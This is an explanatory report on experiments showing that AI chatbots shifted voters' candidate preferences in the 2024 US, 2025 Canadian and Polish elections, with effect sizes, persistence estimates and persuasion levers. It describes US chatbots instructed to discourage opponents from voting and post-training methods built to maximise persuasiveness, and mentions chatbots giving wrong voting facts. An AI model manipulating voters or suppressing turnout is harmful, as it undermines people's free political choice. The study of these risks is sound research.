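# Voter persuasion by AI chatbots in the 2024–2025 US, Canadian and Polish elections

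## What did the experiments test, and how?

Four experiments in 2024 and 2025 tested whether a short conversation with an AI chatbot can change how someone intends to vote. Three concerned national elections: the 2024 US presidential race between the Democrat Kamala Harris and the Republican Donald Trump; the 2025 Canadian federal election, in which Mark Carney's Liberals faced Pierre Poilievre's Conservatives; and the 2025 Polish presidential race between the centrist-liberal Rafał Trzaskowski and Karol Nawrocki, the candidate of the right-wing Law and Justice party. The fourth concerned a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues published the results in *Nature* on 4 December 2025 as *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. Science in Poland lists the team's institutions as Carnegie Mellon, MIT, Cornell, the University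 of Regina and the Jagiellonian University.

There was good reason to expect the chatbots to have little effect. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in the same issue, put a realistic estimate of political advertising's effect on vote choice at less than one percentage point. David Rand, one of the paper's two senior authors, told Scientific American that the prevailing view is that people's minds are extremely hard to change about politics.

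Unlike an advertisement, a chatbot can respond to what a voter says. In its replies to the referees, which *Nature* published in the peer-review file *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), the team cites two bodies of research that made a larger effect than advertising's plausible. Long conversations with canvassers have reduced voters' prejudice, sometimes lastingly, and conversations with AI have weakened belief in conspiracy theories. Vargiu and Nai, who also refereed the paper, thought the research on advertising was irrelevant to a study of dialogue. The team kept the comparison, arguing that research on persuasive conversation deals with prejudice and policy issues, while research on advertising deals with presidential elections.

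The chatbots ran on large language models, programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and use them to write replies. The team randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot, so the groups differed beforehand only by chance, and a clear gap between them afterwards is evidence of what the chatbots did. The team also preregistered the experiments, which means it filed its main outcomes and analyses before collecting the data. This leaves less room to search for a favorable result. The US election experiment had two main outcomes, candidate preference and likelihood of voting, and the other three experiments had one each.

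On the same day, *Science* published a companion paper by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues on what makes conversational AI persuasive (the levers study). Rand (2025) reports in *AI political persuasion papers in Nature+Science* that the study covered 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Rand and Hause Lin co-wrote both papers.

### One participant's session

Participants who joined the US experiment in late August 2024 first rated their candidate preference from 0 (strong support for Harris) to 100 (strong support for Trump), and their chance of voting at all from 0 to 100. They also chose what they would do if the election were that day, with options that included third-party candidates and several kinds of not voting. Finally, they answered questions about their trust in AI, feelings about the two parties, political involvement and demographics.

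The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to a conversation about policy or character. Participants in the policy group picked the most important of 19 issues, such as the economy or judicial appointments, while those in the character group picked the most important of 19 traits, such as integrity or charisma. Each participant then wrote one answer on why the issue or trait mattered and another on how the candidates differed on it. The software passed these answers to the chatbot, along with the participant's intended vote and ratings, so that the chatbot's first message could address the participant's own reasons.

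Lin and colleagues chose each person's top concern because they expected it to produce the largest effects. They later conceded that this choice might have made the effects smaller, since people may already have heard all the arguments about the issue they care about most.

*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the conversation ran for three rounds and took roughly six minutes. Participants' opening messages averaged about 32 words. In one published reply, the chatbot acknowledged that worry about open borders is common, said it was a misconception that Harris supports them, and described her plans for border technology and legal routes into the country.

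Afterwards, participants repeated the main ratings and rated how well the AI had answered questions and how informative it had been. The team surveyed them again between 4 October and 2 November, on average 41 days after the first session, and 1,936 of the 2,306 (84 per cent) replied. This second survey let the team estimate persistence, the share of the immediate change that remained over a month later.

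### The chatbot and its instructions

The US chatbot used three AI agents. The first decided whether the reply needed a web search, the second ran the search if so, and the third wrote the message the participant saw, using any search results. The system combined Perplexity, an AI search service, with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Lin and colleagues built it this way to keep the content accurate and current, which mattered in August 2024 because Harris had replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate only weeks before.

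The standard instructions, the baseline condition, told the chatbot to be positive, respectful and fact-based, to begin by acknowledging the participant's views, and to answer objections with some nuance. It was to argue for its assigned candidate whoever sat at the other end. (A separate AI model later scored the accuracy of what it wrote.)

The US instructions also set a second goal, which depended on the participant. The chatbot was to encourage people who already favoured its candidate to vote. It was to discourage people who favoured the rival from voting, and the instructions suggested arguments for staying at home. Both chatbots had this instruction, so it didn't single out one party's voters. Some of the resulting messages were odd. In one published reply to a participant concerned about the Supreme Court, the chatbot promises in a single sentence to explain why Trump might suit that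 concern and why the participant's vote might not matter much.

The team intended the instruction to simulate the most effective way of shifting votes. In the peer-review file, it concedes that arguing for a candidate and for abstention at once may have confused the message and reduced the effects. The instruction also meant that US supporters and opponents received different treatments, which makes them harder to compare. The team dropped the instruction in the Canadian and Polish experiments. Chatbots there still encouraged supporters to vote but were told not to address turnout with opponents.

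### Samples and conditions

The manuscript first submitted to *Nature* reported only the two American experiments. One referee objected that it covered a single country, that its evidence on persuasive strategies was correlational, and that it relied on one chatbot set-up with carefully crafted instructions. In response, the team ran two more experiments. It chose Canada and Poland because both had prominent national elections coming up and some of its members knew the countries (Lin and Gordon Pennycook for Canada, Gabriela Czarnek for Poland). The team had little time, since Vargiu and Nai dated their first report 17 April 2025 and Canadians voted on 28 April.

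| Experiment | Fieldwork | Participants | What chance decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential election | 22 August to 5 September 2024 | 2,306 | Pro-Harris or pro-Trump chatbot; policy or personal traits |
| Massachusetts ballot measure | Week before the November 2024 election | 501 | Chatbot for the measure, against it, or about cats and dogs |
| Canadian federal election | Before the vote of 28 April 2025 | 1,530 | Pro-Carney or pro-Poilievre chatbot; baseline or no-facts instructions; GPT, DeepSeek or Llama |
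| Polish presidential election | Two weeks before the vote in May 2025 | 2,118 | Pro-Trzaskowski or pro-Nawrocki chatbot; one of four sets of instructions; GPT or DeepSeek |

Most of the additions respond to a specific criticism. The team randomised the underlying language model to address the concern that the results came from a single system. To find out why the chatbots were persuasive, it used what it calls knock-out conditions, in which the instructions forbid one strategy and any drop in persuasion shows how much that strategy had contributed. The no-facts condition, which ran in both countries, told the chatbot to persuade without facts, evidence or reasoned argument. One resulting message compares Carney to a ship's captain and then to a gardener.

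The Polish experiment had two further versions of the chatbot's instructions. In the non-personalised condition, the chatbot was told to make broad arguments for a general audience and to ignore the participant's own concerns, apart from a brief acknowledgement. The non-specific condition removed the advice on how to persuade but kept the goal and the information about the participant. This tested whether the chatbot's persuasiveness came from the researchers' wording. Each of the four Polish versions had about 520 to 540 participants, and each of the two Canadian versions had about 765.

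The Canadian and Polish experiments left out discussion of personal traits because policy had been more persuasive in the United States. The vote question also changed to fit each country's elections. Canadians elect a local member of parliament, so the survey asked which party they would vote for in their own district, though the 0–100 scale still compared the two leaders. Poles answered the vote question once for the first round and once for a possible runoff.

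The US participants came from two online survey panels, Prolific and CloudResearch Connect. They were 46 per cent Democrats, 38 per cent Republicans and 16 per cent independents, and they had volunteered for paid studies, so they are not a representative sample of the electorate. In the United States, 151 people left partway through, as did 164 in Canada and 262 in Poland. Dropouts would undermine the random assignment if one chatbot drove away more people than the other, but Lin and colleagues found no sign of that in any of the three countries.

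### Two ways of measuring a change

None of the election experiments had a neutral group. Everyone met a chatbot that argued for one side or the other, and the main result is the difference between the two groups. In its simplest form the calculation fits

preference after = *a* + *b* × chatbot + *c* × preference before

where "chatbot" is 0 for one side and 1 for the other. The number *b* is the treatment effect, the gap between people assigned to opposing chatbots once their earlier answers are taken into account. The full models add terms for the type of conversation and for how the factors interact.

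This kind of treatment effect combines the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposing candidates. If one chatbot moved its group two points towards Harris and the other moved its group two points towards Trump, the treatment effect would be four points. An estimate that compares one advertisement with no advertisement includes the effect of only one message, so the two figures can't be compared without adjustment.

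Lin and colleagues also report the pre-to-post change, which is how far a group's answers moved from just before the conversation to just after it. This measure shows which voters each chatbot moved, but it is more prone to error. People don't give exactly the same answer twice, and someone who starts at 98 can move down much further than up. Some of an opponent's apparent movement towards the chatbot's candidate could therefore be noise. The treatment effect largely avoids this problem because it compares two groups whose answers contain the same noise.

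The ballot experiment, on a Massachusetts proposal to license and legalise psychedelics (Question 4), did have a control. People in the control groups had the same kind of conversation, but with a chatbot arguing that cats are better than dogs. The experiment grouped people by their initial support for the measure on a 0–100 scale. Strong opponents (below 20) talked with either a chatbot arguing for the measure or the control chatbot. Strong supporters (above 80) talked with either a chatbot arguing against it or the control chatbot. People in the middle talked with a chatbot arguing for or against it. Nobody at either extreme talked with a chatbot that shared their view of the measure, so everyone had room to shift towards the chatbot's position. The comparison among strong opponents is weak because it rests on only 99 people.

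Vargiu and Nai objected that a score of 50 on the candidate scale could mean a participant liked both candidates equally, disliked them equally, or had no interest in either. They also argued that forcing a contrast might exaggerate the chatbots' influence. The team replied that answers to the plain vote question, which offered more than two choices, shifted to a similar degree.

Another referee argued that an analysis with dozens of tests will produce some false positives. Lin and colleagues then added a standard correction for the number of tests and labelled as exploratory the analyses they had not preregistered, including those of accuracy and persuasive strategies. One secondary comparison in the ballot experiment was no longer statistically significant, so they cut the sentence that relied on it.

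### What participants knew, and the safeguards

Published accounts differ on what participants knew. According to the supplementary information from Lin and colleagues, US participants read a notice before the chat saying that the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact, that they should be open and honest, and that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental. The notice did not name the model. The journal's press summary, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), describes participants as "aware that the AI would try to persuade them". In Cornell's own account, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, Waldron (2026) says only that everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

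The supplement is the closest source to the experiment, and its account fits its description of the debriefing, when the team disclosed that the chatbots had been instructed to persuade. The team would have had little reason to disclose this if participants already knew. US participants were therefore probably not told until afterwards that the AI had taken a side, though many must have guessed within a message or two. This bears on the results because people may be less guarded with a partner they believe is neutral.

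MIT's committee on research with human participants ruled the US study exempt, a category for research it considers low-risk. The debriefing warned people not to treat the chatbot's messages as impartial advice, described the limits of generative AI, called voting a crucial right and responsibility, and pointed to official election websites and non-partisan fact-checkers. The team said it debriefed participants before the election to avoid affecting the actual vote. Waldron adds that randomising the direction of persuasion kept the experiments from shifting opinion overall. As a result of this caution, the evidence consists of what people said about their preferences and intentions, not records of how they voted.

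The team published the numerical data, the analysis code and the instructions. It withheld the conversations and the software that ran them, but considers requests for them case by case. It worries that others could use the conversations for post-training, the training a language model receives after its initial training on text, to build a more persuasive chatbot.

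## How far did the chatbots move voters, and would they do so in a real campaign?

The chatbots shifted candidate preference in all three national elections, by a few points in the United States and by much more in Canada and Poland. The table gives the treatment effects Lin and colleagues report for the baseline condition. The 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, is in brackets.

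| Election | Candidate preference (points) | Stated vote for Harris, Carney or Trzaskowski (percentage points) | Stated vote for Trump, Poilievre or Nawrocki (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) | 3.1 (1.7 to 4.4) | 2.2 (1.0 to 3.4) |
| Canada | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) | 8.4 (5.1 to 11.8) | 9.8 (6.7 to 12.9) |
| Poland (first round) | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) | 9.5 (4.5 to 14.4) | 6.3 (2.2 to 10.3) |

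The treatment effects here are differences between people who talked to opposing chatbots, so a single chatbot accounts for about half of each effect. In Canada, the pro-Carney chatbot moved its group 4.6 points towards Carney, and the pro-Poilievre chatbot moved its group 5.2 points towards Poilievre. These shifts total 9.7 points, close to the treatment effect of 10.0. Each Polish chatbot moved its group by 5.2 points.

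News reports also gave a figure of ten points for Canada and Poland, but for a different measure. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes it as the shift among people whose chatbot argued for their less favoured candidate. The two figures match because these people made up about half of the participants and accounted for most of the shift.

The American results followed a similar pattern, but the shifts were smaller. When the conversation was about policy, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. (Science News reports the larger shift among Harris voters, but Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports it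 among Trump supporters, as AIhub does.) Voters who already supported the chatbot's candidate moved little. *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* notes that most of them had little room to move because they started at or very near their candidate's end of the scale.

Conversations about policy also moved voters more than conversations about character. The regression implies a treatment effect of about 3.8 points for policy and 1.9 for character, compared with 2.9 overall.

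### The ballot measure

The effects on views of Massachusetts's psychedelics proposal were mostly larger. Among people without a strong view, those who talked with the chatbot arguing for the measure ended up 22.7 points more favourable (17.0 to 28.5) than those who talked with the one arguing against it.

The results for people with strong views compare a persuasive chatbot with the control, so they don't need to be halved. Strong opponents became 14.8 points more favourable, though the interval is wide (6.0 to 23.7) because the group was small. Strong supporters became 5.6 points less favourable (2.3 to 8.9).

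The effect extended to related questions. Among people without a strong view, the gap between the two groups was 16.1 points on legalising psychedelics in general, 8.9 on legalising drugs in general and 5.3 on legalising synthetic drugs. Support for legal cannabis did not change detectably in any group.

### Votes and turnout

One referee pointed out that a Trump supporter who moves from 100 to 98 would still vote for Trump. Participants were also asked how they would vote, and their answers partly address this objection. In the United States, stated support for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points among people who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot, and stated support for Trump rose by 1.4 points among those who talked with the pro-Trump one. The American vote-choice analysis was exploratory, but the Canadian one was preregistered and found much larger shifts. The effects were larger still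 in Poland, where support in a hypothetical runoff rose by 11.4 points for Trzaskowski and 13.3 for Nawrocki.

Few American participants said they had changed how they intended to vote. Rand put the share at roughly one in 25 in the United States and one in ten in Canada and Poland, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. Lisa Argyle, a computational social scientist at Purdue University who wrote a commentary on the studies for *Science*, told Science News that the chatbot changes how warmly people feel about the opposing candidate but not their view of their own candidate.

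The results for turnout are weaker. On a 0–100 scale for the chance of voting, Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot finished 2.2 points higher than those who talked to the pro-Harris one. The equivalent gap among Harris supporters was 2.1 points. Both gaps arose because the chatbots made their own candidate's supporters more likely to say they would vote. The chatbots were also told to discourage opponents from voting, but opponents' stated likelihood rose by 0.2 and 0.4 points, neither distinguishable from zero. The typical participant had already answered 100, which left no room for a rise. Among people who started below 100, the gaps were 4.0 points for Trump supporters and 5.2 for Harris supporters.

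This result did not replicate consistently. In Canada, the chatbots had no significant effect on turnout among either side's supporters. In Poland, the pro-Trzaskowski chatbot raised his supporters' stated likelihood of voting by 4.4 points (1.0 to 7.8), but the pro-Nawrocki chatbot had no detectable effect on Nawrocki's supporters.

The Canadian turnout figures also show why pre-to-post changes should be interpreted cautiously. Carney supporters who began below 100 rose by 5.4 points after talking to the pro-Carney chatbot, while those who began at exactly 100 fell by 1.2. The fall is more likely to be noise in the answers of people who could only move down than a real loss of enthusiasm after a chatbot urged them to vote. Such noise could also have inflated the 3.9-point shift among Trump supporters, many of whom started near the end of a scale.

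### Why the American effect was smaller

Lin and colleagues offer three reasons, all conjectures. American participants had already heard a lot about Trump, and to a lesser extent about Harris, so new facts may have had less effect. The US race was effectively between two parties. The American chatbots were also told both to persuade opponents and to discourage them from voting, which may have muddled their message.

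None of the experiments separates these explanations, because country, instructions and election all changed at once. The ballot measure result fits the first explanation best, because American participants moved a lot on a question most of them had probably thought about much less than they had about Trump. This evidence is suggestive at most, since a ballot question differs from a presidential race in many other ways.

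Other explanations for the smaller American effect look less promising. Half of the American conversations were about character, which worked less well than policy, but even the policy conversations produced less than half the Canadian or Polish effect. Trust in AI doesn't explain the gap either. Within each experiment, people who trusted AI more tended to move further, but average trust was lower in Canada (42 out of 100) than in the United States (54). Average political interest was similar in all three samples.

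### How much of the effect lasted

To estimate persistence, the team used the second American survey, about six weeks after the first, to check whether people who had moved further during the first session were still further from where they had started. The regression has the form

(later answer − first answer) = *a* + *b* × (answer just after the chat − first answer) + *c* × first answer

*b* would be 1 if all of the change lasted and 0 if none of it did. The estimate was 0.34 (0.23 to 0.44), which implies that about one point of the 2.9-point treatment effect lasted. The team also tried assuming that everyone who did not return for the second survey had gone back to their original opinion. That lowered *b* to 0.25, which would leave about 0.7 points.

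A simpler test is to check whether the groups originally assigned to the two chatbots still differed. The gap between them had shrunk to 26 per cent of its original size, about three quarters of a point, and was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Lin and colleagues argue that this test was too weak to detect the remaining effect, because the effect had shrunk and there were fewer people to measure it in. They simulated 400 scenarios in which part of the effect lasted. The simple comparison detected it in 41 per cent of them and the regression in 85 per cent. A non-significant result was therefore fairly likely even if part of the effect had lasted, so it doesn't show that the effect had vanished.

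The regression has more statistical power but loses some of the protection of random assignment, because people were randomly assigned to chatbots but whether they changed their minds was not random. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis is correlational. They consider confounding very unlikely, because a confounding influence would have to change a person's answer during the roughly eight minutes between the first two ratings and still be present a month later.

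For outside events that seems right. Ordinary noise in people's answers is a bigger problem. Suppose a voter's settled position is 60, but she happens to answer 56 the first time and 60 on both later occasions. In the data this looks like a four-point change that lasted completely, even if the chatbot had no effect on her. Including the first answer in the regression doesn't fix this, because among people who first answered 56, those whose settled position is higher will tend to give higher answers both times afterwards.

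If the chatbots did nothing, and all three answers were equally noisy readings of a fixed opinion, *b* would come out at just under 0.5. The simulations could not reveal this because they add no measurement noise to the first two ratings. The American election experiment also had no neutral group to show what *b* would be without persuasion.

So the one-third figure is less certain than its narrow interval suggests. A comparison based on random assignment gives some better evidence that part of the effect lasted. At the second survey, people who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were still 3.0 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris (0.4 to 5.5). But this analysis was exploratory, and the matching figure for Trump was almost exactly zero. News Central TV also reports that about half of the persuasive effect in the British research lasted a month. A reasonable guess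 is that less than one point of the American effect survived, and possibly none.

### The comparison with adverts

AIhub describes the 3.9-point shift among likely Trump voters as roughly four times the effect of adverts tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections, which implies that an advert is worth about one point. That is close to Vargiu and Nai's estimate of less than one percentage point, but their estimate is for vote choice. The 3.9 points are movement along a preference scale, and someone can move that far without changing their vote.

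The 3.9 figure also favours the chatbots. It covers only one of the two chatbots, only conversations about policy, and only the people whose views had the most room to shift, whereas an average advert effect includes everyone who saw the advert. A fairer comparison would use half the overall treatment effect, about 1.4 points per chatbot, or the shifts in stated vote of 2.1 and 1.4 percentage points. If an advert moves voters by close to one point, a conversation moved them perhaps one and a half to two times as much. The multiple would be higher if adverts have a much smaller effect than that.

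The researchers described their results more cautiously than the news coverage did. In the peer-review file, they wrote that the effects were "not that much larger than effects observed from traditional political advertisements", particularly in the US presidential experiment. Rand told Scientific American that the shift in the US was "not a huge effect".

The effects were much larger in Canada and Poland, at about five points per chatbot. But the adverts in the benchmark ran in American presidential elections, where the team conjectures that voters are unusually hard to move by any means. The difference between Polish chatbots and American adverts may therefore reflect the country as well as the medium. The conversations also held people's attention for about six minutes, much longer than most adverts do.

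### From a paid survey to a campaign

The participants in these experiments had signed up for survey panels and agreed to talk to an AI, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be easier to persuade than those who would never opt in. A campaign also can't pay every voter to go through three rounds of argument with a chatbot. Ethan Porter, a disinformation researcher at George Washington University who did not work on the study, told The Spokesman-Review that outside experiments, it will be very hard to get people to engage with these chatbots at all.

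Voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved most in the experiments, but they also have the least reason to start a conversation with it. In a hypothetical but plausible case, if a campaign contacts 100,000 of its rival's supporters, 2 per cent of them have the full conversation, and 2 per cent of those change their vote, the campaign gains 40 votes. Raising the share who have the conversation would help as much as making the chatbot more persuasive, but the experiments contain almost no information about that share.

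Rival messages would weaken the effect further. Vargiu and Nai note that real voters see many competing messages and can ignore any of them. In the experiments, each person talked with one chatbot, with no reply from the other side. If both campaigns used equally persuasive chatbots on the same voters, much of the effect might cancel out.

Participants may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Random assignment doesn't remove this problem, since participants would feel a pull towards whichever candidate the chatbot had just argued for. But persuasion dropped sharply in the no-facts condition, where people had just as much reason to be polite, which suggests politeness isn't the main explanation. It could still account for some of the measured effect.

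The experiments recorded no real votes, and people don't always act on the preferences they report. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested behaviour directly in two preregistered experiments with 14,779 people. Conversations with AI raised the signing of real petitions by 19.7 percentage points, so chatbots can influence more than survey answers. But the researchers found no evidence that effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour were correlated. A 2.9-point shift in preference therefore can't reliably be converted into votes, and an estimate could be too high or too low. Signing a petition is also much easier than voting, which people do in private and often weeks after the conversation.

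Newer survey experiments fill some gaps in the design. For example, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment on immigration with a placebo group that watched an unrelated video. But its participants also came from Prolific, so it remains unclear whether the results would hold for ordinary voters.

### The 2026 midterms

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that campaigns in the 2026 US midterms experimented with AI texting, mainly to hear from more voters than before and sometimes to persuade them. Texting partly solves the opt-in problem, because the voter only has to reply. But this use is not evidence that the texts changed votes. To find out whether they did, a campaign would have to choose at random whom to text, then compare those voters with the ones it didn't text. It could check turnout against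 official records, but it would still have to ask people how they voted.

Unwanted contact may also hurt a campaign. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine that a campaigner or an AI chatbot had contacted them to change their mind on an issue. Its subtitle refers to "persuasion and AI penalties", which suggests that people hold both the attempt to persuade and the use of AI against a campaign. But a campaign's realistic alternative may be a human volunteer, and another paper is titled *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026).

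Voters also start political conversations with chatbots on their own. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reports that some midterm voters used AI to research their ballots and even to choose candidates. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports that millions of Americans turn to AI for election information, and that chatbots got voting facts wrong and recommended candidates. These voters already give chatbots the attention that a campaign would struggle to get. But general-purpose chatbots aren't instructed by default to argue for one side, as the chatbots in the experiments were, so the experimental effects don't carry over directly.

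Campaigns would like to influence those answers too. Jordan Haines, chief technology officer of Run for Something, a liberal-leaning group that encourages people to stand for office, told Marketplace that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots say about them (*Candidates campaign for AI attention*, 2026). Haines works with candidates and was giving an opinion about their control over the answers, not about how far that control would shift a voter's choice.

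## What made the chatbots persuasive?

Lin and colleagues first analysed the American conversations. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, separately scored each conversation 0, 0.5 or 1 for the chatbot's use of each of 27 persuasion strategies. The team then used lasso regression, which shrinks the weight of weak predictors to zero, to identify the strategies that predicted attitude change. According to the peer review file, politeness, factual argument and personalised replies were associated with more persuasion, while negativity and attempts to stir up anger were not.

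Fifteen of the strategies came from an earlier review of tactics that researchers have studied and campaigns have used. OpenAI's o1 model suggested 16 when the team described the task and asked how it would approach it. Four strategies appeared on both lists. The combined list mixes what a chatbot says, such as testimonials, with how it says it, such as pushiness. Vargiu and Nai told the team that the analysis felt "a bit like a hodgepodge".

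The team dropped another of o1's suggestions, answering objections, because a chatbot can only do so when a participant objects, and people who object are probably harder to persuade. But the same problem affects strategies that stayed on the list. Someone who writes at length about their worries gives the chatbot more to personalise, and may also be more willing to change their mind. Personalisation would then predict persuasion even if it had no effect. The knock-out conditions in Canada and Poland avoid this problem because the team randomly assigned the chatbot's instructions.

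### Removing one strategy at a time

The regression estimates how much the treatment effect changes when the chatbot's instructions change. In Canada, the effect fell by 5.88 points in the no-facts condition, from a baseline of 10.05 to 4.17. The table gives the same calculation for each condition.

| Condition | Treatment effect (points) | Change from baseline (95 per cent interval) |
|---|---|---|
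| Canada, baseline | 10.0 | |
| Canada, no facts | 4.2 | −5.9 (−9.3 to −2.5) |
| Poland, baseline | 9.9 | |
| Poland, no facts | 2.2 | −7.7 (−11.8 to −3.7) |
| Poland, non-personalised | 8.4 | −1.6 (−6.0 to 2.9) |
| Poland, non-specific | 8.1 | −1.8 (−6.3 to 2.7) |

Forbidding the chatbots to use facts and reasoned argument removed about 60 per cent of their persuasive effect in Canada and nearly 80 per cent in Poland. The pro-Nawrocki chatbot without facts had no detectable effect overall, and Nawrocki's supporters ended 3.3 points closer to Trzaskowski. The chatbot may have backfired, or the shift may be noise from measuring people who start near the end of a scale.

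The evidence from stated votes is weaker. In Canada, the effect on voting for Poilievre fell from 9.8 to 2.9 percentage points when the chatbots argued without facts. The effect for Carney fell from 8.4 to 4.4 points, but that drop was not statistically significant, and neither were the drops in the effects on the first-round Polish vote. Still, all the estimates fell, and the vote question is a coarser measure than the 100-point scale.

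Removing personalisation made no significant difference to persuasion. This changed the paper's argument, because the first draft had presented personalisation as one of the main reasons the chatbot was persuasive. The coding confirms that the chatbot personalised much less when instructed to, and it also did less empathic listening, storytelling and rapport-building. But the interval allows for a loss of up to six points, more than half the baseline effect. The Polish result therefore shows that a chatbot can be persuasive without much personalisation, but it doesn't rule out that personalisation helps.

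Another question, raised by Vargiu and Nai, is whether the chatbots were polite and factual simply because their instructions told them to be. In the non-specific condition, which dropped the detailed advice on how to persuade, the Polish chatbots used almost the same mix of strategies, except for less storytelling. So these models use facts and politeness by default when their task is to persuade. In the peer review file, the team reports a Bayes factor of 23.8 in favour of no difference in persuasiveness, meaning that the data fit "no difference" about 24 times better than the alternative it was compared with. A Bayes factor depends heavily on how large a difference the alternative allows for, and the interval in the table is still wide.

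Comparisons between language models have the same limitation. In Canada, GPT's baseline effect was 11.0 points, DeepSeek's was 0.4 lower and Llama's was 2.4 lower. In Poland, DeepSeek's was 3.7 points higher than GPT's. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the confidence intervals extend about six points either side of each estimated difference. The experiments show that several models can persuade voters, but they were too small to establish that the models are equally persuasive.

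### Was it the facts?

The no-facts instructions barred the chatbot from using not only facts but also "rationality, counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations". They also omitted the baseline advice to address concerns and counterarguments thoughtfully, so a participant who raised a specific objection might have received a metaphor in reply. The chatbot could have become less persuasive because it had no facts, wasn't allowed to reason, or seemed evasive.

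A referee made much the same criticism and called the instructions "extremely lobotomizing". The referee also found them contradictory, since they told the chatbot to focus on a candidate's qualifications without giving specific facts about them, and asked what an unspecific fact would be. The team replied that it had adapted the instructions from earlier research on conspiracy beliefs and that the instructions had worked as intended. The chatbots almost stopped using evidence and turned to storytelling, rapport and enthusiasm. The team also published sample messages to show that the chatbots were still making recognisable arguments.

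That reply addresses the worry that the chatbots produced nonsense. It doesn't separate the effect of facts from the effect of reasoning, because the team's coding found that the no-facts chatbots also made fewer pre-emptive counter-arguments and did less to prompt careful thought. The safest conclusion is that evidence and reasoned argument together accounted for most of the chatbots' effect. Separating the two would require one chatbot that reasons without citing facts and another that lists facts without arguing from them.

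Other explanations have had less testing. A referee suggested that people might find a machine more objective than a person. The team doubts this, because recent working papers found that presenting the same kind of persuasion as human or AI made no significant difference to belief change. Politeness predicted persuasion in the American data, but no experimental condition removed it, and the team leaves its effect to future research.

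### The challenge to motivated reasoning

In the experiments, opponents of the chatbot's candidate moved most, and they moved much less when the chatbot didn't use evidence. This is nearly the opposite of what theories of politically motivated reasoning predict. Those theories hold that political loyalties lead people to dismiss facts that conflict with their existing views, so a campaign should gain little from presenting unwelcome evidence to its opponents and should do better by appealing to their identity, values or emotions. Draft text quoted in the peer review file describes the results as "starkly inconsistent" with these predictions.

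That is a fair objection to a strong version of the theory, in which unwelcome facts have no effect or harden people's views. It doesn't rule out a weaker version, in which people give unwelcome facts some weight but less than welcome ones. The experiments can't measure that difference because most supporters had so little room to become more supportive. The setting may also have made people more receptive, since they were talking privately with a courteous program and the American participants had read that it was neutral. The same facts from a rival party's canvasser might meet more resistance.

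### The levers study

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested more possible causes of persuasion, with far larger samples. In three experiments, UK adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot that argued for a set position, and rated it again. Participants could stop after two turns, but conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

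Each effect here is that of a single chatbot, measured against a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The average effect was 9.4 points, compared with about five per chatbot in the Canadian and Polish elections. The effect may be larger here because opinions on a single policy are less settled than opinions about party leaders, though the samples and countries also differ.

Conversation made the chatbots more persuasive than a written message alone. A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved readers 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people 2.9 points more than that. With GPT-4.5, the message moved readers 6.9 points and conversation added 3.6. Between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month, somewhat less than the half reported in the press. Experiments by Argyle and colleagues in 2025 had found no clear gain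 from dialogue or from customised messages, but Hackenburg and colleagues describe that work as smaller, and a small experiment could easily miss a three-point gain.

#### Model size and post-training

Larger models were modestly more persuasive, with a rise of 1.6 points (1.1 to 2.1) for each tenfold increase in the computing power used for initial training. The rise was 1.8 points in the cleanest comparison, among open models to which the researchers gave identical post-training for ordinary conversation. Size was not reliably related to persuasion among models that companies had post-trained using their own undisclosed methods.

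OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved people 8.6 points, and its March 2025 version moved them 11.8. The newer version also beat GPT-4.5 (10.5) and Grok-3 (9.1), both thought to be much larger. In a direct comparison, the two GPT-4o versions differed by 3.5 points, more than the 3.2 points the researchers would predict from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Participants were randomly assigned to a version, so differences between the versions caused the gap. The researchers attribute the gap to post-training, assuming that the two versions were otherwise the same, which only OpenAI could confirm.

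This gap also helps explain why the election experiments found no significant difference between models. A difference of three points per chatbot would appear as about six points between opposing chatbots, which is roughly the smallest difference those experiments could detect. The newest models in the levers study date from spring 2025, and AI companies have since released several generations of newer models, so its ranking of particular models may no longer be very useful.

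The researchers also tried two kinds of post-training designed for persuasion. The first, supervised fine-tuning, trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. It added only 0.3 points, which was not significant. The other used a reward model, a separate version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one that the reward model predicted would be most persuasive.

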